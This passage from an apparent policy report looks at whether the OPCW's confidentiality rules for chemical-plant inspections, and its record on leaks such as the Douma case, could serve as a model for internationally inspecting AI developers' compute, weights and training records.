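The other inspector, Brendan Whelan, later challenged his censure at the tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. Transcend, a website sympathetic to the two men, reports that he won and received damages. This weakens the OPCW's case against him, but we can't tell from the award alone whether the tribunal ruled for him because the accusation was wrong or because the procedure was unfair.

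The inquiry's independence is also open to question. Arias ordered it and his deputy led it, and when Arias presented its results, he also defended the disputed Douma report. Using outside investigators made the inquiry fairer, but the inspectors still had some reason to distrust it.

How the files got out matters more to a chemical company than who was right about the cylinders. If the investigators' forensic analysis is correct, an inspector gave outsiders files with the same classification as a process flow diagram, and the investigators established what was on the USB drive only after the assessment had appeared online. The OPCW's system of access records and written permissions did not stop him. Even with the drive and the power to question staff, the investigators could not trace the last step of the assessment's path to the website.

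The claim that there has been "no major breach" since 1997 is wrong if it refers to the OPCW as a whole, because the organisation itself calls these breaches serious. It may still be true that no major leak of a company's secrets has occurred, but such a leak might go undetected. The Douma leak became known because someone published the assessment to influence a political argument, whereas an inspector who sold a recipe would want to keep the sale secret, as would the buyer.

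### How much the clean record can prove

Suppose that every inspection has the same small chance *p* of causing a leak, that the inspections are independent, and that someone notices every leak. The chance of seeing no leaks in *n* inspections is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance is 5 per cent when *p* is approximately 3/*n*, and statisticians often treat higher values of *p* as implausible.

For 3,000 inspections, the upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1 per cent per inspection. For 4,900, it is about 0.06 per cent, or one leak in every 1,600 inspections, which would be a very good record.

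But some leaks would surely go unnoticed. If people notice only a share *d* of them, the limit rises to 3/(*nd*).

| Share of leaks noticed | Upper limit per inspection, 3,000 inspections | Upper limit per inspection, 4,900 inspections | Upper limit on total leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0.06% | 3 |
| One in two | 0.2% | 0.12% | 6 |
| One in ten | 1% | 0.6% | 30 |
| One in a hundred | 10% | 6% | 300 |

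If people noticed one leak in ten, there could have been up to about 30 leaks without anyone publicly reporting one. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Inspections since 2015 have lowered the upper limit on the leak rate, but not on the total number of leaks.

Nobody knows the value of *d*. Ten per cent seems more realistic than 100 per cent, because an inspector would be only one of several suspects. If *d* is 1 per cent, the clean record is almost no evidence that leaks are rare. Even if 1 per cent of inspections had caused a leak, or about 49 leaks in total, there would still be about a 61 per cent chance that nobody had noticed any of them.

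The assumption of independence also makes the record look stronger than it is. Leaks would probably come from a few dishonest inspectors, each of whom visits many plants. Suppose 500 people had worked as industry inspectors since 1997. Even if every dishonest inspector had been caught, the record would only suggest that fewer than about 0.6 per cent of inspectors were dishonest. A single dishonest inspector could have leaked secrets from dozens of plants.

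The average also hides differences between plants. Schedule 2 sites, which often have the most to lose, received about a fifth of the industry inspections in 2024. If their share had been similar since 1997, they would have had about 1,000 inspections in total, and their upper limit would be about 0.3 per cent, even if someone noticed every leak.

Another problem is that the calculation covers only inspections, so it would leave out a leak of a facility's declaration from a foreign ministry. At the end of 2024, governments had declared about 5,500 industrial facilities, more than 27 times the number of inspections that year.

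The argument does not depend on a perfectly clean record. If one industrial leak came to light, the upper limit on noticed leaks would rise from 3 to about 4.7, which is still below 0.1 per cent of 4,900 inspections if people noticed every leak. A confirmed case would matter more as evidence of how likely people are to notice leaks, especially if it had gone unnoticed for years.

### Why no industrial leak has surfaced

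Good rules are one possible explanation. They probably prevent careless leaks, because an inspector who takes no drawings away cannot lose them. But the Douma case suggests that the rules are much less effective against someone who has decided to break them.

Inspectors may also see little worth stealing. Most of their visits are to fourth-category plants, where their access is most limited, and they rarely take samples. But the Monsanto trial showed that an experienced chemist can pick up valuable secrets even on a short visit.

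Spies also have easier methods, as the Office of Technology Assessment predicted. A competitor usually wants a particular process, and placing an agent among the inspectors would be a very slow way to get it. At the 2024 rate, a given fourth-category plant has about a 3 per cent chance of inspection in any year. If the OPCW had 100 industry inspectors and chose three at random for each visit, the agent would expect to visit that plant about once in 1,000 years. For a Schedule 2 plant, the wait would be about 180 years.

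This argument is weaker against opportunists. An inspector who happened to see something valuable could look for a buyer afterwards, and a government that wanted industrial information in general would not care which plant it came from. Inspectors know they will visit many plants, even if they cannot choose which ones.

Some leaks may also have happened without becoming public. A company may not want customers or investors to know that it has lost its main advantage, and the OPCW could keep its own investigation confidential. The OPCW published its report on the Douma leak after the leak had already caused a political scandal, and it would have had less reason to publish a report about a stolen recipe.

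A large, traceable theft in the United States would be harder to keep quiet. The victim could claim compensation from the government, and members of Congress who had opposed the treaty would have wanted to hear about it. A long series of obvious American leaks is therefore unlikely. This argument is weaker for small losses, and for companies in countries where a complaint would bring no money.

The most plausible explanation is that inspections are a poor way to steal a particular process, and that the rules remove many of the remaining opportunities. I put less weight on the inspectors' honesty, because the record provides little evidence about it. This explanation is also consistent with some undetected leaks, since spying through inspections could still work occasionally.

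The chemical industry has continued to support the treaty, which is evidence for the same conclusion. Van Sloten reaffirmed that support on behalf of the industry's global association in 2018. Three bodies representing the chemical industry and scientists attended the States Parties' annual meeting in November 2025, and the OPCW recorded no complaint about leaks under the agenda item on its relations with them.

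Associations would probably hear if a large member suffered a serious leak, but they are less reliable sources on small specialty producers, which may not be members. An anonymous survey of inspected companies would provide better evidence, particularly if it asked whether rivals had copied their processes and compared the answers with those of similar companies that had never been inspected.

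## How the same rules would apply to an AI developer

No treaty gives international inspectors the right to enter companies that develop AI. Several groups of researchers have worked out how such inspections might operate, and some use the OPCW as a model.

### Proposals for AI inspections

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (Uppsala University, June 2026), relies most directly on the chemical precedent. It proposes a new treaty organisation modelled on the OPCW, "especially for industry participation". It analyses 33 arms control treaties and finds that agreements among many countries used inspectors from an international organisation about ten times as often as agreements between two countries.

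The proposed organisation would monitor AI computing continuously, much as a worldwide network of stations monitors for nuclear tests. It would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit when the data looked odd or when a member country asked, and would also make routine visits to the most important sites. A suspicious pattern of computing could trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without a government's request. But the article does not explain how the organisation would protect companies' secrets, and such protection was the chemical industry's main condition for cooperating.

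In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) studied the OPCW alongside four other arrangements for controlling dangerous technology. They expect governments to allow more openness about AI if they think the risks are greater. They also point out that the United States rejected a proposed method of verifying the Biological Weapons Convention because of concerns about proprietary information. Other industries with secrets will not necessarily accept inspections as the chemical companies did.

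The more technical proposals borrow mainly from nuclear arms control. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, starts from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. In March 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that powerful AI could kill everyone, published a short guide to verification methods. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that inspectors could visit data centres under an arrangement like the START treaties, which let American and Russian officials inspect each other's nuclear forces. So far, the chemical precedent seems to have influenced ideas about the institution more than ideas about its technical methods.

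*The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) points out that the OPCW cannot make an AI company submit its model evaluations to outside review or disclose its internal test results. A challenge inspection could in theory reach an AI company's offices, but only to look for a breach of the chemical weapons ban. Inspecting AI development would need a new treaty, or at least new powers.

### What inspectors would check

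A developer trains a model by processing huge amounts of data on specialised chips, usually thousands of them in one or more data centres. An agreement could limit the computing used in training, require safety tests before a model's release, or ban further development of a model that failed them. Baker and colleagues argue that inspectors would face much the same problem under each of these rules, because they would have to establish which models, data and code a developer used before they could test them.

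One proposed framework separates declared from undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors would check that the developer trained the model as it said and that the model meets the agreed rules. For undeclared computing, they would check that known data centres had done no other large-scale work and that no data centres were hidden. The Convention's routine and challenge inspections divide the work in a similar way.

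Baker and colleagues cover only work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. This would leave most users of AI alone, just as the Convention's thresholds exempt companies that handle small amounts of a chemical. They describe six sources of evidence:

- security features built into the chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
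- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Any one of these could in principle verify compliance by itself, so a cheater would have to defeat several at once. The last three need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and whether they keep quiet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around the first three until researchers make much more progress.

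*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly concludes that governments could not verify rules on data centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. The report assumes that developers will learn to spread training across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, which would force inspectors to cover small sites too. A threshold based on the size of each building would then be easy to evade, so inspectors would have to add up a developer's chips across all its sites.

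MIRI thinks inspectors could start counting chips, checking them for tampering and installing cameras almost immediately. Testing what a model can do is harder because the science of evaluation is still young. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made a related criticism of a federal framework proposed by OpenAI, saying that the framework's risk evaluations and outside audits relied on methods that did not yet exist. Under a treaty signed now, governments could therefore learn more about where chips are than about how they are used.

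### An AI developer's secrets

Each of these checks could expose something valuable.

| Secret | What an outsider could gain | Check that might expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working copy of the model | Testing the model or repeating part of its training |
| Training code and methods | Ways to train a better model at lower cost | Repeating part of the training |
| Training data | Material for a rival model, perhaps including private information | Repeating part of the training or checking for banned data |
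| Computing records | The size and timing of the next model | Checking a computing limit |
| Unreleased test results | The model's weaknesses and dangerous abilities | Checking that the developer did the required safety tests |
| Customer data | Customers' own secrets | Checking how people use a released model |

The weights are the most valuable thing to steal because they contain the result of training, which can be very expensive. They are also easy to carry. In a common format, a model with 300 billion weights takes up about 600 gigabytes, which would fit on a pocket-sized drive.

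Test results may be dangerous as well as commercially sensitive, because a detailed report on a model's most dangerous answers might be useful to a terrorist. According to Sofi, OpenAI and Anthropic have both advertised for specialists to examine whether their models could help someone make chemical weapons.

An AI developer may hold far more customer data than a chemical plant's list of buyers, including contracts, medical questions and unpublished code that customers typed into the model. Inspectors who check only how a company trained a model have little reason to see this material. Without it, though, inspectors would find it harder to check compliance with rules about how people use the model.

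### Chemical safeguards and their AI counterparts

Most of the Convention's safeguards have a plausible counterpart in AI, but few of those counterparts are ready for international inspections.

| Chemical safeguard | Possible AI counterpart | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of plants and quantities | Declarations of data centres, chips and large training runs | Proposed |
| Thresholds in kilograms or tonnes | Thresholds in chips or computing operations | Exist in some laws; proposed for treaties |
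| Three confidentiality classes | Redaction, or similar classes for AI secrets | Redaction exists in California; classes are only an idea |
| Facility agreements | Access agreements for each developer or data centre | Exist for voluntary model tests; proposed for inspections |
| Documents locked up at the plant | Weights, code and data kept on a secure computer at the site | Proposed |
| Blinded analysis | Secure computing that reveals only the result of a test | Prototype |
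| Inspectors' secrecy agreements | Secrecy agreements for AI inspectors | Common in business; proposed for inspections |
| American compensation for leaks | A government's promise to pay for leaked AI secrets | Only an idea |

Of the Convention's rules, thresholds have the most developed counterpart in AI law. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB-53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶. These laws treat all operations alike, whereas the Convention sets lower limits for more dangerous chemicals. MIRI calls training compute "a useful, though imperfect, proxy" for a model's abilities, and as methods improve, developers can get the same abilities from fewer operations.

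Redaction is a weaker substitute for the confidentiality classes. Anthropic has proposed transparency rules under which companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and details that would endanger public safety or the model's security. The company would choose what to redact, while under the Convention the company's government chooses the class. Redaction protects a secret by withholding it from the reader, so an AI inspectorate that had to hold sensitive records would still need something like the OPCW's classes to decide how to handle them.

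A facility agreement for a data centre could specify which rooms inspectors may enter, what equipment they may connect and which questions they may ask. It could also list the files that must not leave the building. Drafting the agreement in advance would matter even more than at a chemical plant, because an inspector with a few minutes of access to the wrong computer might be able to copy a model.

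Several technologies could do for AI what blinded analysis does for chemical samples. One is the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that hides its data from the rest of the computer and can prove which program it is running. An inspector could run an agreed test there and see only whether the model passed. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, already sells chips with this feature. MIRI warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced government, so the table lists the technology as a prototype.

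Harack and colleagues propose adding a data centre that both sides have verified and that could run calculations on secret data without revealing the data to either side. At the developer's own site, it would resemble the locked cabinet of drawings at a chemical plant. A shared data centre in a neutral country would serve more developers, but they would have to send their secrets there, probably encrypted.

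Compensation is the least developed idea in the table. A law could copy the American rules for chemical companies and make the government pay if an inspector leaked a model. The current drafts in Congress deal more with harm caused by AI companies. For example, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

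### Checking a computing limit

Suppose that a treaty limits the training of any one model to 5 × 10²⁵ operations. An invented developer declares that it trained a model on 16,000 chips for 60 days and stayed under the limit. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 60 days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the most that the chips could have done is:

16,000 × 10¹⁵ × 5,184,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁵ operations

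This is above the limit, so counting the chips cannot show that the developer complied. With only 9,000 chips, the maximum would have been 4.7 × 10²⁵, which is below the limit, and the inspectors could have ended the inspection without learning anything about the model.

In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so they do far less than the maximum. The developer's private records show that the model has 300 billion parameters and learned from 18 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). A standard rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

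6 × (3 × 10¹¹) × (1.8 × 10¹³) = 3.24 × 10²⁵ operations

If the records are right, the chips ran at 39 per cent of their maximum speed. They would have had to average more than 60 per cent to break the limit. The true total could be 50 per cent higher than the recorded one and still be legal, so fairly rough measurements would be enough to check compliance. A developer that recorded 4.9 × 10²⁵ would need much more precise measurements to show that it had stayed within the limit.

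A developer could cheat by inventing records that show inspectors a smaller training run than the real one. Baker et al. and MIRI both suggest checking for this by repeating part of the training on hardware that both sides trust. Suppose the developer saved 1,000 copies of the weights, one about every 86 minutes, and gave the inspectorate a digital fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file but reveals nothing useful about its contents. The inspectors would choose ten of the 86-minute intervals at random. For each interval, the trusted computer would load the weights saved at its start, repeat the training with the same code and data, and compare the result with the next saved copy.

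If half the intervals were false, the chance that ten picked at random would all be genuine is about one in 1,000. The comparison would have to allow for tiny differences in arithmetic between computers. A cheat might also design code and data that passed the test without matching the real training, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved problem.

The developer could also keep accurate but incomplete records. It might have trained the model faster than it declared, then used the remaining time to train it further. Repeating the declared intervals would not reveal this, because that work did happen. But the trusted computer could measure how quickly the chips can do the work. If they could finish an 86-minute interval in 56 minutes, the developer would have had enough spare time to reach the limit. Power meters could help show whether the chips were busy during that time.

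A careful cheat would give the inspectors deliberately slow code, so they would need to know how fast well-written code could run on those chips and how much power it would use. Baker and colleagues consider this another open problem, and the sensors, trusted computers and tamper-proof enclosures also need more work.

The inspection would divide the evidence as follows:

| Evidence | Who or what examines it | What leaves the site |
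|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, dates of the run | Inspectors | The figures, under a confidentiality label |
| Power readings | A sealed device that both sides have checked | Nothing |
| Weights, code and data for ten intervals | The trusted computer, which then erases its copies | Nothing |
| Match between repeated and original training | The trusted computer | Yes or no for each interval |
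| Total computing | The trusted computer, using all the results | Yes or no: under the limit |

Even these disclosures have commercial value. A competitor who knew the number of chips and the dates could assume that the chips ran at 40 per cent of their maximum speed and estimate the total at 3.3 × 10²⁵, about 2 per cent too high. Inspectors could also work out the exact total if they could keep asking whether it was below 4 × 10²⁵, then 3.5 × 10²⁵, and so on. The facility agreement would therefore have to fix the question in advance.

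The inspection might also take longer than a visit to a chemical plant. Ten intervals contain 14.4 hours of work for all 16,000 chips. A trusted computer with 800 similar chips would need about 12 days to do the same work, compared with the usual maximum of four days for an inspection at a Schedule 2 site. The computer could stay at the data centre permanently so that inspectors would not have to wait.

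None of this would catch a developer that continued the training at a secret data centre. To do that, governments would have to rely on intelligence, whistleblowers and the tracking of chips.

### Access that governments already have or want

Government testers already examine some models before release. In August 2024 the American testing institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models from leading developers. The American announcement described the access but not how the testers would protect what they learned. Because the agreements were voluntary, a company could negotiate its own terms, such as letting testers question a model without giving them its weights.

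That freedom may be shrinking in the United States. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading AI executives signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of advanced models on 29 September 2026. A White House body called the SI Force has since given developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues suggest that the government's current approach amounts to requiring approval before release. The auditors' contracts will presumably determine which secrets they may see and what happens if they reveal them.

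The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models before internal use or release, and the Commerce Secretary could block a dangerous release. Most of the measures would take effect only after 18 months. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise due process but do not mention trade secrets. Federal law already makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation, which would give companies some protection.

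These evaluators would probably learn far more than an OPCW inspector does on a short visit. But they would work for the company's own government, so the company would have less reason to worry about foreign competitors. They would resemble the officials of a National Authority more than international inspectors, and an international inspectorate could conceivably build on their work.

Two other proposals in Congress, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would use independent organisations to check the companies. A July 2026 summary of an earlier version of FRONTIER (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives the clearest confidentiality terms of the three. Companies would undergo an annual audit and publish a redacted report of it. They would also publish a report on each new model, from which they could remove trade secrets and cybersecurity details. The redactions would keep secrets from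 the public, but the auditors would still have to see some of them.

A more intrusive bill from 2025 would require developers to give an Energy Department programme their code, training data and weights on request, or pay at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The government could therefore request the files a thief would most want, whereas a chemical plant can keep its drawings on site.

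Governments have only begun to address this internationally. France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The United States and China did not. The signatories promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents, but set no deadlines. The Dutch government published the text as a diplomatic statement rather than a treaty (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026), so a company that wanted legal protection for its secrets would still need a separate agreement with each tester.

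## Whether such rules would be enough to protect AI secrets

The case for copying the Convention's confidentiality rules is an argument from precedent. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), for example, takes the OPCW's mix of declarations, inspections and sampling as a model for overseeing AI computing. Supporters rarely spell the argument out, but it needs four premises:

1. Chemical companies feared leaks much as AI developers do now.
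2. Confidentiality rules helped persuade the chemical companies to accept inspections.
3. The rules then prevented serious leaks.
4. The same means can protect AI developers' secrets.

The history of the negotiations supports the premise about persuasion, although the chemical industry first backed a ban for other reasons, mainly to protect its reputation. The premise about leaks is weaker, because the theft of a recipe might go unnoticed and OPCW investigators found that an inspector had given outsiders Highly Protected files about Douma. Even if both premises are true, they apply to AI only if AI developers have fears similar to the chemical industry's and the safeguards also work on a different kind of secret.

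### What the two industries fear

Chemical companies and AI developers both worry that an inspector will help a competitor. AI developers also worry about foreign governments that want the technology for themselves. At most chemical plants, trade secrets and military secrets were separate problems, because a cheaper way to make a dye, for example, has little military value. An advanced AI model may be both a company's best product and something a rival country's armed forces want.

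Rival governments have let each other's inspectors into very sensitive places before. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recall that thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under a 1987 treaty, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the Americans were there to check that no truck left with a banned missile, which they could do without learning how the factory made the permitted ones.

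An industry that fears for its trade secrets may also oppose inspections even if a similar industry has supported them. In the 1990s, the drug industry lobbied against a verification plan for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). The United States later rejected such a plan, although the talks had other problems too, including disputes over biodefence and export controls, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*. The drug industry has much in common with the chemical industry, which lobbied for inspections in the same decade.

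The possible losses are also much larger. The invented thiodiglycol company lost $4 million, whereas Baker and colleagues describe the largest AI projects as billion-dollar undertakings. The loss from leaking a $1 billion model would be 250 times as large. The US government could compensate a developer for that, but a small country hosting a data centre might not be able to. Compensating the developer would also do nothing for other victims if a hostile government used the model for cyberattacks.

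On the other hand, AI secrets may lose their value faster. A good chemical process can stay valuable for decades, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI progress at 6 to 24 months. A treaty could therefore let developers hand over their evidence after a delay, an arrangement Harack and colleagues expect the inspected side to prefer. Daley objects that other countries get no warning if a banned training run is discovered after someone has copied the model. Delay would suit a rule about keeping accurate records better than a rule meant to stop a dangerous model.

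AI developers have the same fears as chemical companies, plus some that those companies mostly did not have. AI developers' governments also have more reason to share those fears, which makes consent harder to get.

### Copying weights and remembering methods

The Monsanto engineer who played the spy at Luling learned enough to save a competitor time and money, but the competitor would still have had to build a plant and make the process work. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished product and needs only suitable chips to run it.

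However, weights are in one respect easier to protect from an inspector than the name of a catalyst, because nobody can memorise them. At one number a second, it would take about 9,500 years just to read the 300 billion weights of the invented model in the computing example. A thief would need a storage device or a network connection, and a well-run site can search visitors and control what leaves its computers.

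Training methods are more like the catalyst. An inspector who read the code might notice a trick that made training much cheaper and later explain it to a rival in a sentence or two. The Convention's rule of keeping documents at the plant would help protect weights if the site was secure, but it would not stop an inspector from remembering a method. To protect its methods, the developer would have to keep inspectors from reading the code.

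### When the evidence is the secret

At the thiodiglycol plant, inspectors could check the mass balance without knowing what the catalyst was. An AI developer may find it harder to separate its secrets from the evidence. Under Baker and colleagues' scheme, it would have to declare its weights, training code, and training and usage data, which make up most of its valuable intellectual property. It could not redact the sensitive parts of the code, because a developer that was cheating could hide the violation there.

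Some rules would require companies to reveal much less. A declaration of how many chips a company owns, and where they are, would be far less useful to a competitor. Harack and colleagues think that someone walking through a data centre would learn little beyond the building's layout, the hardware and its connections, which are what an inspector would come to check. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* suggests that inspectors visit only randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment.

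Rules like the Convention's could therefore work reasonably well for a treaty that only counted chips. If the treaty also restricted what models can do, someone or something would have to examine the models. Baker and colleagues would leave this to computers that report only the result, so secrecy would depend more on the computers than on the inspectors' discretion.

### Few developers and interested governments

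The OPCW stores information under codes that hide which plant it concerns. This offers some protection because governments have declared about 5,500 facilities. But only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, so a reader could often identify the developer from the size and date of a training run, even if its name were hidden.

Daley warns that even very brief reports, taken as a series, might show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. A rival could combine them with satellite images, data on power use and job advertisements to estimate when the next model will be ready. It could also keep the reports and analyse them again with better AI, much as a chemist can reanalyse a stored sample with a better instrument.

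Daley's remedy is to design the monitoring so that inspectors learn whether the inspected side is complying without seeing the surrounding information, and so that the inspected side can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks. Daley considers this unproven for a whole treaty against a determined government.

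Having so few developers would also make spying easier. In the earlier example, an agent among 100 OPCW inspectors would visit a particular fourth-category plant about once in 1,000 years. Suppose an AI inspectorate also had 100 inspectors, picked three at random for each visit, and visited each of five developers four times a year. The agent would then visit a particular developer about once every eight years, and one of the five about every 20 months. If the inspectorate had only 30 inspectors, the agent would visit one of the five twice a year.

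Governments could reject inspectors from rival countries, as they can under the Convention. The United States and China might then reject each other's citizens and rely on inspectors from other countries. This would make spying harder, but a government that badly wanted a model could try to recruit one of those inspectors.

Some proposals would require sharing the information with rivals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites a nuclear safeguards rule that inspectors must take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". Yet the treaty's technical body would pass all the information it received or produced to the American and Chinese governments. Both would find the treaty easier to trust because they could check the evidence themselves. But the confidentiality rule would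 give an American developer little protection from the Chinese government, which is probably the government it fears most.

### Changing methods and scarce inspectors

The States Parties amended the OPCW's confidentiality policy in 2005 and 2017, but twelve years is a very long time in AI. A limit on training computation might already miss important progress, because some models gain new abilities by computing for longer when answering a question. The list of what inspectors may see could also become outdated if a number that seemed harmless turned out to reveal a new method.

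The general parts of the policy should last better. They are based on who would suffer damage from a disclosure and who would gain an advantage, and these criteria apply as well to a training method as to a catalyst. A treaty could fix the criteria and let a technical body update the details every few months. But governments would have to trust that body more than they trust the OPCW, whose Executive Council must approve new entries in its chemical database.

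Recruitment may be harder to fix. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The OPCW also limits its inspectors to seven years, after which they need another job. An AI inspector's best offer might well come from a competitor of a company he had inspected. Even if he sold no documents, what he remembered would make him more useful to his new employer.

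Harack and colleagues suggest that people who see very sensitive material might have to accept a ban on working for any government or leading AI company for some years. That would be a stronger safeguard than the OPCW's secrecy agreement, but the inspectorate would probably have to pay people during the ban to attract good applicants.

### What makes AI easier to inspect

The largest AI projects are hard to hide because they need thousands of advanced chips and a great deal of power, and they leave evidence before the model is finished. The supply of chips is also concentrated. Harack and colleagues point out that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates the manufacture of those chips. The OPCW could inspect only about 3 per cent of eligible fourth-category plants in 2024, whereas an AI inspectorate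 might visit every very large data centre several times a year. The inspectorate would lose much of this advantage if developers learned to spread training across many small sites.

Another advantage is that computers can check digital records and then erase them. The main reason for optimism in *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) is that both sides can read the checking program in advance and make sure it passes on only the agreed answer. They cannot check an inspector's mind in this way. The non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the approach with private data from more than one organisation.

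Developers already let some outsiders test their models, but Harack notes that these testers can usually only ask the model questions, and do not see its weights, algorithms or training data. Such testing therefore doesn't show that developers would let anyone examine how they made a model.

Ordinary software offers a closer precedent. Microsoft and Huawei let governments examine their source code in tightly controlled rooms, according to Harack and colleagues. The companies presumably do this to win or keep customers, and they choose the terms. An AI developer might accept similar inspections more readily if they led to sales.

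### Three ways to protect a secret

An AI treaty could protect secrets by law, by limiting what people see, or by technical means.

| Protection | What it assumes | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal promises | Someone can trace a leak and punish the culprit | Available now |
| Limits on human access | Inspectors can do their job without seeing the most valuable material | Ready for counting chips, largely untested for examining models |
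| Technical barriers | Both sides trust the equipment and nobody can break into it | Shown to work on a small scale, but not against a major government |

*Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's draft treaty to restrict AI research relies heavily on legal promises. It would allow auditors to work permanently inside selected high-risk organisations, and their reports would keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible. Such a promise should deter careless auditors and those with a career to lose. But, as Daley writes, "'trust the inspector' is not a security architecture", and the promise would do much less to deter a spy whose government would protect him afterwards.

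Limiting what inspectors see works better if they don't need to see much. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that greater access, such as physical inspections of data centres, can often substitute for technology that is not ready. This would help verification but could make secrets harder to protect, since inspectors with more access will usually learn more.

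Harack and colleagues describe a much stricter arrangement for disputes that computers cannot settle. Human assessors would examine agreed material inside a closed facility and send out only a yes or no for each judgement. In the most extreme version, they would then live and work in isolation for years so that they could not repeat what they had seen. Harack and colleagues think this would be unworkable in most cases, which seems right.

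Technical barriers could avoid the problem of human memory. The most readily available kind uses security features inside AI chips to run a test on secret data, but these features have a poor record. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this type made by Intel and its competitor AMD. Hardware flaws often cannot be repaired, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

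Harack thinks that today's chips are probably secure enough for commercial models but would not count on them if the United States or China tried hard to break in. A major government may want to steal a commercial model, so developers need to consider how capable the likely thief is, whoever owns the model.

Another option is to run the tests on separate computers that the inspectors would supply and secure. The developer would control the room and everything that left it, so neither side would have to trust the other completely. The equipment could be simpler than the newest AI chips, which would make it easier to check for hidden functions. Harack and colleagues thought in 2025 that some devices broadly of this kind might take only several months of focused work to develop, although others needed more research.

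A data centre in a neutral country, guarded by both sides, could apply the same idea on a larger scale. Each side might keep the right to erase or destroy the machines if someone attacked the site. Harack and colleagues said construction could plausibly begin at once, but that some of the security problems had no publicly known robust solution. The data centre would also become an extraordinarily attractive target if several developers sent their secrets there.

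Someone must also decide which tests to run. Baker and colleagues compare fixed programs, human auditors and AI auditors. A fixed program reveals the least but cannot investigate unexpected results. Human auditors can, but they will remember what they find. An AI auditor could investigate and then have its memory erased, which makes it the most promising choice in principle. But the best AI auditors might have to come from the companies under inspection, and those companies' rivals would have good reason to distrust the auditors.

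The Convention relies mainly on law and on limits to what inspectors see, with blinded chemical analysis as a modest technical addition. An AI treaty would need to rely mainly on technical safeguards to keep weights and training code from a rival government. Legal promises would still matter, because someone has to run the equipment honestly.

### The nuclear alternative

Some researchers prefer to start from nuclear safeguards, the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to make sure countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) compares 24 of the agency's tools with possible AI versions but takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency.

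The best reason to prefer this model is that nuclear and AI inspectors would both have to track something countable. Nuclear inspectors check that no declared material has gone missing, and AI inspectors could do the same for chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes how the nuclear inspectors measure material, check the layout of facilities and keep them under surveillance. For undeclared sites, they also rely on tips from national intelligence agencies.

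Nuclear inspections are also much more intensive than chemical ones. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, or roughly two per facility. The OPCW carries out about one industry inspection a year for every 25 eligible sites. A few enormous data centres would probably need inspections at closer to the nuclear rate, with cameras and seals between visits.

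The nuclear model is less useful for protecting trade secrets. The IAEA's duty to protect commercial information is a legal promise, much like the Convention's. Krawec suggests confidential inventories of data-centre hardware, but rates this as hard to do at present because no international body has the power to demand them.

Nuclear-style accounting can detect stolen uranium because the facility has less of it afterward. It could also show that nobody had moved an AI developer's chips, but it could not rule out theft of the model, because copying the weights leaves the originals and the hardware in place.

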